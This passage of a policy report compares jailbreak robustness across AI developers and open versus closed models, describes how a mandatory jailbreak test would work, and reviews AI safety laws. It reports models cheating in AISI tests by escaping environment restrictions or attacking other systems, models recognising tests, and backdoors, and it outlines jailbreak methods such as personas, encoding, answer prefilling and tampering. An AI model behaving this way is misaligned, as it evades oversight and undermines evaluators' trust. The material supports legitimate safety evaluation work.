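Developers seem to have considerable influence over whether their models cheat. The UK's AISI ran cybersecurity tests with an automated monitor that looked for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's view that training techniques substantially affect this behaviour and that capability alone does not explain it. The kind of cheating also varied by company. GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet or attacked other systems, while Claude models got around their test environment's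 restrictions. AISI regards its figures as minimum estimates because the monitor may have missed some cases.

### Separating developer from openness

Of the 24 models in Gray Swan's public jailbreaking contest in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's family of open-weight models, was the easiest, at 11.4%. The two models differ in both developer and openness, so comparing them can't show which was responsible for the difference in robustness.

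A regression, which estimates the influence of several factors at once, can help when there are enough models. A simple one would be:

attack success rate = developer's level + *b* × openness + unexplained variation

Openness is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. Each developer has its own level, which represents whatever its models have in common. The number *b* is then the average difference between open-weight and closed models from the same developer.

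Only developers that release both open-weight and closed models provide any information about *b*. All of DeepSeek's models in the poetry study were open-weight, so the regression would fit equally well whether their high attack success rates were attributed to DeepSeek or to openness. Anthropic's models present the same problem because they were all closed. Only OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral had both kinds in the study, so just 10 of the 25 models help to estimate *b*.

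On the hand-written poems, OpenAI's open-weight models had an attack success rate 52.5 percentage points higher than its closed ones. Alibaba's and Mistral's open-weight models had lower rates than their closed ones, by 20 and 12.5 points respectively. The regression gives more weight to developers with more models of each kind, so OpenAI gets about half the total weight. This gives *b* = 19 points, compared with a raw difference of 27. On the converted poems, *b* is 6 points and the raw difference is 21.

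A good part of the raw difference therefore reflects which companies publish their weights. The models tested from Anthropic and xAI resisted the poems fairly well and were all closed, while those from DeepSeek resisted them badly and were all open-weight.

The remaining effect is very uncertain. The standard error is about 11 points for the hand-written poems and 5 for the converted ones, so the true effect could be zero in either case. Leaving out OpenAI changes *b* to about −16 points for the hand-written poems and to almost exactly zero for the converted ones, so the estimate depends heavily on one company. A single number is also a poor summary because openness appears to make a large difference at OpenAI and a difference in the opposite direction at Mistral.

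The evidence that robustness varies by developer is much stronger, because the differences appear among both open-weight and closed models. On the converted poems, OpenAI's open-weight models averaged 16%, while every other developer's averaged between 47% and 72%. Among closed models, the averages ranged from 4% for OpenAI to 77% for Mistral.

### Comparisons within one developer

A few other comparisons also hold the developer fixed. The agent tests included both gpt-oss-120b and several closed models from OpenAI. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025) provides two more pairs, from a test of automated grading. The researchers hid persuasive instructions in incorrect student programs, asked six models to grade the programs out of 100, and measured the average number of extra marks awarded.

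In the results table, higher numbers mean the attacks worked better. The closed model in the agent tests is GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework.

| Developer | Test | Open-weight | Closed | Less robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hand-written poems | 57.5% | 5.0% | Open-weight |
| OpenAI | Converted poems | 16.1% | 3.8% | Open-weight |
| OpenAI | Direct attacks on agents | 46.5% | 58.8% | Closed |
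| OpenAI | Indirect attacks on agents | 28.5% | 46.7% | Closed |
| OpenAI | Manipulated grading | 2.1 marks | 4.7 marks | Closed |
| Alibaba | Hand-written poems | 70.0% | 90.0% | Closed |
| Alibaba | Converted poems | 69.1% | 55.4% | Open-weight |
| Mistral | Hand-written poems | 82.5% | 95.0% | Closed |
| Mistral | Converted poems | 67.4% | 77.2% | Closed |
| Google | Manipulated grading | 3.4 marks | 4.7 marks | Closed |

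The closed models did worse in seven of the ten rows, but this is weak evidence that closed models are less robust. Several rows involve the same models, and gpt-oss-120b's results in the agent tests partly reflect its low capability. The grading study measured whether a model could be manipulated into giving a bad mark, which has little to do with whether it would refuse to help make a weapon. The open-weight models in that study were also fairly small, and a weaker model may ignore hidden instructions because it is bad at following instructions.

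Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. Alibaba's 20-point difference on the hand-written poems amounts to four poems, and it reverses on the larger set. The table does show that OpenAI's large difference on the hand-written poems isn't typical. A developer's open-weight models aren't consistently worse at resisting prompts than its closed ones.

### Size, age and capability

Even two models from the same developer usually differ in more than openness. They may differ in size, for example, and the effect of size on robustness isn't consistent. In the MLCommons benchmark, the smaller models lost far more of their safe behaviour under attack. In the poetry study, smaller models often did better. The attack success rate on the hand-written poems was 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 90% for Flash and 100% for Pro. But it was higher for the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models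 (65%) than for the larger one (50%).

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that some small models may not understand the metaphors well enough to recognise the harmful request, and so never answer it. Maple and colleagues similarly suggest that some models may have been unable to decode prompts in code or unusual characters, which could explain why these attacks produced unsafe answers less than 15% of the time, compared with 36% for role-play and templates. A model that fails to understand an attack gets the same score as one that understands it and refuses, even though the first model's successor might understand the attack and comply.

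A model's age also matters, because developers learn about new attacks and train against them. OpenAI's newer models did better in the agent tests, where direct attacks in OpenClaw succeeded 39% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 29% against GPT-5.5. But Mistral's closed Magistral Medium came out seven months after its open-weight Mistral Large, and attacks written as poems succeeded against it more often.

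Open-weight models trail closed ones in capability by several months, so it is hard to choose a fair pair to compare. A pair matched on release date will probably differ in capability, and vice versa. Researchers could add size, release date and capability to the regression, but the poetry study is too small to support so many factors. Gray Swan's results on chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and would be a much better basis for the calculation if enough developers contributed both open-weight and closed models.

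### Bare models and filtered services

Most comparisons of open and closed models compare a model on its own with a service that may include filters. Bisconti and colleagues accessed the models through their usual interfaces, with default settings. A closed model's score could therefore reflect any filtering its provider applied, while an open-weight model's score might reflect only its training.

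Comparing a bare open-weight model with a filtered closed one is a reasonable way to find out what a criminal could get from each product, since that is what the criminal would face. To find out which developer trains its models better, testers would need to compare both models without filters.

On the hand-written poems, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 10% of the time and its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, 50%. If filters caused most of that difference, OpenAI could not have passed on the protection by publishing the weights. If GPT-5's training caused it, OpenAI could probably have made gpt-oss-120b more robust. On the larger set of converted poems, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers 9% of the time, close to GPT-5's 6% and far below the 66% average of Google's closed models. This gives some support to the training explanation, or at least shows that an open-weight model can do well without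 its developer's filters.

Some testers now try to separate the two kinds of protection. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including under adversarial prompts. The index distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. Maple and colleagues expect filtered systems to do better than bare models in future versions of their benchmark, and expect those systems to do better when the model inside is more robust.

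The cleanest test would use a model whose developer both publishes the weights and offers it as a hosted service. Testers could send the same attacks to the downloaded copy and to the service. Developer, size, age and capability would be the same, so any difference beyond chance would come from the hosted version's settings and filters. DeepSeek and Z.AI both release models this way. Repeating the test across several such developers would show how much protection hosting usually adds.

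## How a required robustness test for each model would work

Robustness varies so much between companies, and between products from the same company, that a regulator might prefer to ignore openness and test each model directly. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models but sets no pass mark. FAR.AI proposed one in July 2026, called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, and used it in its comparison of closed flagship models. A law that required such a test would need to cover eight steps:

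1. Choose which models to test.
2. Fix the exact version and settings.
3. Get access to the model.
4. Decide what the attacker can do.
5. Send harmful requests, first in plain words and then as attacks.
6. Score the answers.
7. Compare the scores with a pass mark.
8. Retest when the model or the known attacks change.

### Models and versions

Nobody can test every model, so a regulator needs a rule for deciding which models must be tested. Maple and colleagues ranked open-weight models by Hugging Face downloads over the previous month and selected at most one per company in each of two size groups. This method is repeatable and selects widely used models, but it can miss a dangerous model that is too new to have many downloads. A threshold based on capability or training compute would suit a legal requirement better, because developers could tell before release whether their model had to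 be tested.

The tester then has to specify exactly what it is testing. An open-weight model is a file that doesn't change, but people can run it in different ways. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.AI seemed to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI then checked its setup by reproducing scores that Z.AI had reported on two benchmarks.

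The provider of a closed service can adjust a filter or the model's hidden instructions without changing the service's name, so a test result from last month may no longer apply. Results also depend on the model's settings. Timm and colleagues recorded how much reasoning each model did before answering, because models that reason for longer are generally harder to jailbreak.

Relying on another company's servers can disrupt testing, even of open-weight models. Maple and colleagues selected ten such models but tested only eight, because Together AI, the company hosting them, changed its catalogue shortly after the selection. They could have used the weights of the other two to run the tests elsewhere, at extra expense.

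### Access

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. Z.AI could not refuse the test, see the questions or alter the model partway through. Any university or company with enough computing power could check CAISI's results on an identical copy.

Open-weight models also make it easier to write tests for closed ones. Timm and colleagues drafted many of their harmful requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They had open-weight models rate the requests, because closed models often refused to.

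A tester may need the developer's help to measure a closed model's capabilities. The non-profit SaferAI tried to run the same offensive cyber tasks on GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. The refusals suggested that the safeguards worked, but they also kept SaferAI from learning how capable the model was. CAISI avoided this problem by measuring the capabilities of closed models on versions that are not available to the public and have their outer filters switched off.

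CAISI has no legal power to demand unfiltered versions of models. The agency, which is part of the standards institute NIST, recently changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes evaluations based on voluntary agreements with developers. A mandatory test would need a right of access to the unfiltered model. It would also have to override any terms of service that prohibit adversarial testing and prevent the developer from keeping the test questions.

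### The attacker

The tester should give the imagined attacker the same options a real attacker would have, which depend on how the developer released the model.

| | Closed service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and account checks | On, as customers find them | Off, because a user can leave them out |
| Prompts | Any text a customer can send | The same, plus control over how the model begins its answer |
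| Further training | Only through the provider's fine-tuning service, if it has one | Any training within a set budget |
| Main result | How hard it is to get harmful help | What a copy without refusals adds to existing tools |

Attackers benefit from controlling how the answer starts, because a model is more likely to complete a helpful reply that has already begun. Some providers of closed models don't let customers write the start of the answer.

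CAISI followed only part of this scheme. It tested each model's safeguards as a user would encounter them, with filters on for closed models and no filters added for open-weight models. It did not test copies whose refusals someone had removed, so it describes its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

A fair pass mark is difficult to set if the test allows tampering. Hossain and colleagues studied 21 open-weight models, and every one scored high for harmfulness under at least one tampering attack. If a law required open-weight models to keep refusing harmful requests after hostile training, probably none of today's would pass, and the law would in effect ban open weights. If the law left tampering out of the test, a model could pass even though a skilled attacker could undo its safeguards in an afternoon.

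The better approach is to grade closed and open-weight releases on different results. Developers of closed services should have to show that their safeguards hold, while an open-weight developer should have to show that a copy of its model with refusals removed would not add much danger, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss-120b. Added danger is harder to measure in a standard way. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves someone's ability to cause harm.

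### Running the attacks

FAR.AI's test shows what the fifth step involves for a closed service. Timm and colleagues put together 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half have an obviously harmful purpose. The other half are requests for technical details that have little innocent use, with no reason given. Two outside experts reviewed each of these.

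For the baseline, the researchers sent each request to each model ten times in plain words. They counted the model as compliant if any answer was harmful, to imitate a user who keeps asking.

The researchers built the attacks from 67 components. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. One, for example, asks the model to fill in the harmful part of an unfinished technical manual. The others strengthen or disguise a request, for example by giving the model a persona or putting the text into code. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so the researchers sampled 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, chose another 500.

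Testing all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 conversations per model. FAR.AI saved most of that expense by dropping weak attacks early, separately for each model and area:

| Stage | Requests per area | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% to continue |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% to continue |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% to count as a universal jailbreak |

Even the first stage took 60,000 conversations per model. This stage should miss few of the attacks that matter, because a jailbreak that works 75% of the time will succeed on at least four of eight requests in about 97% of cases, if the judge scores them correctly.

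The expert found far more universal jailbreaks than random search did, but mostly in the same models and areas. For the two models that failed, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two methods' average success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across models and areas. A regulator could reasonably use random search, which is cheap and easy to repeat, to find weak models and save its experts for models that seem robust.

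### Scoring the answers

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers use other AI models as judges. FAR.AI's judge gave three scores: whether the answer complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how much harmful material from a prepared checklist it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough. Timm and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

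Those misses make the 75% criterion stricter than it looks. Suppose a jailbreak really works on 75% of requests and the judge's error rates apply evenly:

measured success = 0.75 × 0.764 + 0.25 × 0.023 ≈ 58%

The jailbreak would fall well short of counting as universal. It would have to work about 98% of the time to reach a measured 75%.

In biology, the judge missed a third of successes. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% on average. The errors can't have been spread evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the older Grok 4.3. But the clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weaker evidence than those for cyberattacks, for example, where the judge missed 11% of successes.

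The judge's miss rate for the most robust models is unknown, because none of the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the labelled sample was a successful attack.

The MLCommons judge had the opposite problem, flagging safe answers more often than it missed unsafe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to keep misses low. They considered its errors too large to publish each model's results by type of harm. They also had limited human labels for correcting it, since a single reviewer labelled most of the 859 answers.

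In a legal test, an automated judge like FAR.AI's would let some weak models pass, and one like MLCommons' would fail some sound ones. A regulator could reduce both errors by having people check a sample of each model's answers, particularly when its score is near the pass mark. People also make mistakes, though. When FAR.AI's reviewers rechecked 84 disagreements between people and the automated judge, without knowing which verdict was whose, they sided with the automated judge in 18.

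### The pass mark

A model meets FAR.AI's standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds the standard covers reliably gets the model to give usable help in the five areas. In the July test, a model met the standard if testers found no universal jailbreak. The 75% criterion makes a failure hard to dispute, because a few badly written requests or scoring errors can't make a model fail. But a jailbreak that works 70% of the time would not count, even though it would usually be enough for someone who needs the answer to a single question.

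MLCommons instead grades each model against a reference model. Near-perfect scores earn the top grade. Below that, a model gets "Very Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is at most half the reference model's, and "Poor" if it is at least three times as high. Maple and colleagues expect this comparison to cancel some of the judge's errors, because those errors also affect the reference model. This grading works for comparing products, but a poor model can get a good grade if the reference is also poor, so a fixed standard makes more sense for a legal requirement.

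FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 tries. That doesn't prove there are none. If a fraction *p* of all the possible combinations work, the chance that 1,000 independent random picks all miss them is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting that chance at 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

Up to about 0.3% of the combinations could work, based on the shortcut 3/*n* that statisticians often use, where *n* is the number of trials. With more than 100 million combinations, that could still be 300,000 working jailbreaks. The calculation also assumes that the judge would have recognised a success.

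A more serious limitation is that the 0.3% applies only to attacks drawn at random from that set, and an attacker who knows what tends to work would choose attacks more likely to succeed. Among the weaker models, the expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be the most effective against well-defended models but take more resources to run. The test didn't cover agents or other kinds of harm, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model. Failing it is more informative, because it means the developer has not adopted defences that other companies already use and have described publicly.

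### The cost of finding a jailbreak

A pass or fail result gives little information about how much work an attacker would have to do, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak. It assumed that the attacker tries random combinations one at a time, tests each on eight requests, and runs a full test of 103 requests only on those that succeed at least half the time. With 103 requests, the attacker can usually distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

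In simplified form:

cost ≈ price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works

Suppose each request costs 5 cents, one combination in ten gets past the first eight requests and is tested with 95 more, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination and tries 50 combinations, so the search costs about $44. Timm and colleagues increase the estimate when the working jailbreaks are close variations on one idea, because these are harder to find by chance than the same number of unrelated jailbreaks.

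The estimated cost for Grok 4.5 ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranged from $307 to $581. The search found no universal jailbreak for biology in either model. Whenever a search found none, the researchers assumed the highest rate of working jailbreaks consistent with that result, about three in 1,000, and reported a cost of more than $14,200.

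That figure mainly reflects how hard FAR.AI searched. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 in all five areas and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show which model is more robust. The real cost could be far higher, and some models may have no weakness to find.

The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker without them would need to spend more, unless they found a working jailbreak on a forum and spent nothing. Without the eight-request check, the estimate for Grok 4.5 on chemical weapons rises from $102 to $719. But the ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried, so the estimates are more useful for comparing models than for setting a legal limit in dollars.

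### Training to the test

A developer that knows the test can train its model to pass without making it much safer. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have blocked the well-known wordings. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret for the same reason, although they took the underlying requests from a public practice set of about 12,000.

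Questions are harder to keep secret in a legal test. A company that fails will want to see the evidence, and any test of a closed service sends the questions to the provider's own computers. MLCommons keeps complete records that authorised auditors can inspect, and similar records could settle disputes without publishing the attacks. The regulator would still need new attacks for each round. It could generate them fairly cheaply with a system like FAR.AI's, which can draw on millions of combinations.

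A model can also pass by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. Testers can detect this by putting harmless questions in the same jailbreak formats. If the model refuses those as well, it has learned to recognise the format, and a harmful request in a new format might get through.

### Models that suspect a test

Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, as Bengio and colleagues reported. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the results will make them look safer than they are in ordinary use. Testers could compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't, but if it nearly always suspects one, they would have few cases without suspicion to use in the comparison.

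This is probably a smaller problem for jailbreak tests than for alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves when it could act against its developer's or user's wishes. A criminal and a tester may send exactly the same text. The model then can't tell them apart, so if it refuses the tester, it should also refuse the criminal. An alignment evaluation often depends on an invented workplace or computer system, where small unrealistic details can reveal that it is a test. A regulator that wanted to test for cheating or sabotage as well as misuse would need much more realistic settings.

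The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report on Chinese models that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that standard evaluations may not detect. For example, a model could have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. CAISSI's job includes looking for backdoors in foreign models, but a random search for jailbreaks would be very unlikely to find the trigger.

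### Retesting

A test result goes out of date when the model changes. FAR.AI tested models from four companies in the week of June 29, 2026, then ran a second round two weeks later to include newer models from three of them. Developers of closed services should also have to report changes to filters and hidden instructions, since outsiders might not notice them. A regulator could check for changes by sending a small, secret set of attacks at random times and repeating the full test if the results shift.

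An open model's original weights never change, but other people publish modified copies, and testing thousands of them would be impractical. If the original test included tampering, its result already gives a rough idea of what a copy with its refusals removed can do. The regulator could then retest only the popular copies that someone has trained to be more capable in a dangerous area.

New attacks can also make an old pass meaningless, even if the model hasn't changed. The provider of a closed service can respond by adding a defence. The best-defended models in FAR.AI's test seem to have needed more than a year of such improvements. For open-weight models, a later failure is mostly useful as a warning to users, so the test before release has to be more demanding.

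### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government already carries out many of these steps on Chinese open-weight models. CAISI began with DeepSeek's models in 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they trailed American models in performance and security. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and published its report on GLM-5.2 in July.

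The GLM-5.2 results depended heavily on the kind of request. CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten agent tasks that weren't openly malicious but required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The model never refused. A test with only openly malicious requests would have given it a fairly good mark.

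On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It did better against hijacking by instructions hidden in emails or documents. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones.

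CAISI and the UK's AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot launched the hosted model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

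The agencies did this in a week, but they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relied on one benchmark and was less certain than their estimates for other models. The agencies could have tested the model more thoroughly if they had been able to download the weights, but then everyone else could have downloaded them too.

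### Capacity and calls for mandatory tests

Computing is a modest part of the cost of testing. FAR.AI's random search could find a jailbreak for a weak model for a few hundred dollars or less. People with the right skills are scarcer. FAR.AI's test required experts in weapons and cybersecurity to review the requests, five staff to label answers, and an experienced red-teamer to design attacks. A test of open weights would also need people who can retrain a large model. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would struggle to do all this for every major release.

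A regulator could have developers pay for approved outside testers and limit its own staff to checking the testers' work. That would increase testing capacity, but testers who depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient. The regulator should therefore choose the tester and repeat some tests itself.

The EU already requires tests for models with systemic risk. In the US, NTIA's 2024 report recommended requiring audits where the government had the authority. More recently, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed requiring the government itself to assess models. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of the CNAS report, describes a plan for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major model release. The assessment would cover jailbreaks and the hijacking of agents.

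FAR.AI addresses its recommendations to developers and doesn't ask for a law. Government purchasing could also make tests nearly compulsory for some companies. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI models at the purchasing stage.

The 72-hour deadline looks optimistic. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and the limited assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days. An assessment within three days could run a standard set of jailbreaks, but it would leave little time for retraining the model or checking the judge's errors. It would also come after publication, when people already had the weights.

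Requiring a test before a model's weights are published would allow more time for testing without necessarily delaying the hosted product. Moonshot planned to leave up to 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 allowed two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A law could require such a gap and give testers the weights at its start, so they could try tampering with the model before the public can.

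## Rules that attach duties to developers

A test before release examines a single model, and the developer can weaken its monitoring or security afterward. Some lawmakers have therefore placed duties on developers themselves. California does this for companies that train the largest models, and New York will from January 2027. Neither state exempts open-weight models or adds duties for them.

### California's SB 53

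Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US safety law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Revenue from any business counts, including advertising.

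When releasing a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a short report covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

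SB 53 sets no pass mark. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow that framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is at least €15 million.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk, set out in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), covers what the developer does as well as what the model can do. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

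The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). This resembles NTIA's marginal-risk test, except that existing open-weight models do not count as alternative sources. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion to justify a release because a competitor's downloadable model gives the same answers, so each release does not lower the standard for the next.

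SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. An open-weight frontier model therefore needs the same report as a closed one. The security part of the framework covers only unreleased weights, as in the EU's Code of Practice.

SB 53 regulates developers, but most of its duties concern their frontier models. For example, SB 53 would probably not require a report if OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b today, even though OpenAI is a large frontier developer, because the model used about 3% of the compute threshold for a frontier model.

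### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed on March 27, 2026, as closely tracking SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, one of the main changes was to define large developers by revenue instead of compute.

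| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
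| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Required outside audit | No | No |

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and the attorney general can enforce parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers will pay for the oversight through assessments, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and academic research is exempt.

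*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval memo on a provision particularly relevant to open weights. If an unaffiliated person has modified a model involved in an incident, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This allowance is sensible because the developer can't inspect a copy on someone else's computer, but it also means that regulators will learn least about incidents that follow from tampering.

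Congress could replace both laws. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, leaked in autumn 2026, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the bill was clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version.

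### The vetoed bill, SB 1047

A year before signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire independent auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer that caused such harm by failing to meet these duties.

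The bill would have affected open weights more than SB 53 does, although it did not single them out. A developer would have remained responsible for modified copies of its model unless whoever modified them had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so the developer would still have had to take reasonable care over a copy without refusals.

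Critics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that this would discourage companies from publishing weights. They also objected to a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, which is impossible for downloaded copies. Supporters answered that legislators had amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and that taking reasonable care does not mean guaranteeing against harm.

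Few open-weight developers would have been affected at first. The largest open model of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the threshold. For later models, the effect would have depended on capability. No known defence reliably survives retraining, so a company that published a very dangerous model would have struggled to show reasonable care. A company whose model added little to what people could already download could have shown it much more easily.

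In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on size, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. SB 53 has the same weakness, but its duties are much lighter.

### The argument for regulating the entity

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the fullest defence of developer rules. It proposes regulating companies that have certain characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

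One argument for attaching duties to developers is that a model's properties are poor triggers for regulation. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. Compute is also becoming harder to define. Regulators have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to produce synthetic training data, and two states could reach different answers about the same model.

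A rule that imposes new duties when a company finds a dangerous capability in its model gives the company a reason not to look for one. Outside testing reduces this problem, but governments still depend heavily on what developers discover about their own models.

Another argument for placing duties on developers is that many risks come from their conduct, which testing a public model would not reveal. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to screen employees who could sabotage its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. It might also use one model to build or monitor others, so that a flaw in the first spreads to the rest.

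Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. They contrast banks with drug manufacturers, which usually can't make a drug more dangerous through bad management once it has left the factory.

The comparison works well for a closed model, which depends on its provider's continuing filtering and monitoring. But a published set of weights is much more like the drug, because what the developer does after release has almost no effect on the copies people hold. The argument for continuing supervision is therefore weaker. The company's practices still matter before release, when it decides what training data to filter, which attacks to test and whether to publish the weights at all.

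A developer rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Companies constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, and requiring a full report after every small change would be excessive. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosures about new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything the company is training, storing or deploying, with additional reports on major decisions. A decision to publish weights would be an obvious candidate for an additional report.

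They leave open how strict the duties should be, from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. They also accept that, as a possible intermediate step, a law could use compute to decide which companies it covers and then regulate those companies' conduct more widely. SB 53 is close to this but adds a revenue test.

### Uneven models and small companies

The developer accounts for most of the variation in models' resistance to poetic jailbreaks, as we would expect if some companies work more carefully than others. But Google's models differed widely in how often they cheated, so an inspector who looked only at a company's flagship could badly misjudge its cheaper products. A developer rule can handle this by covering every model the company releases, but it should not give them all the same safety rating.

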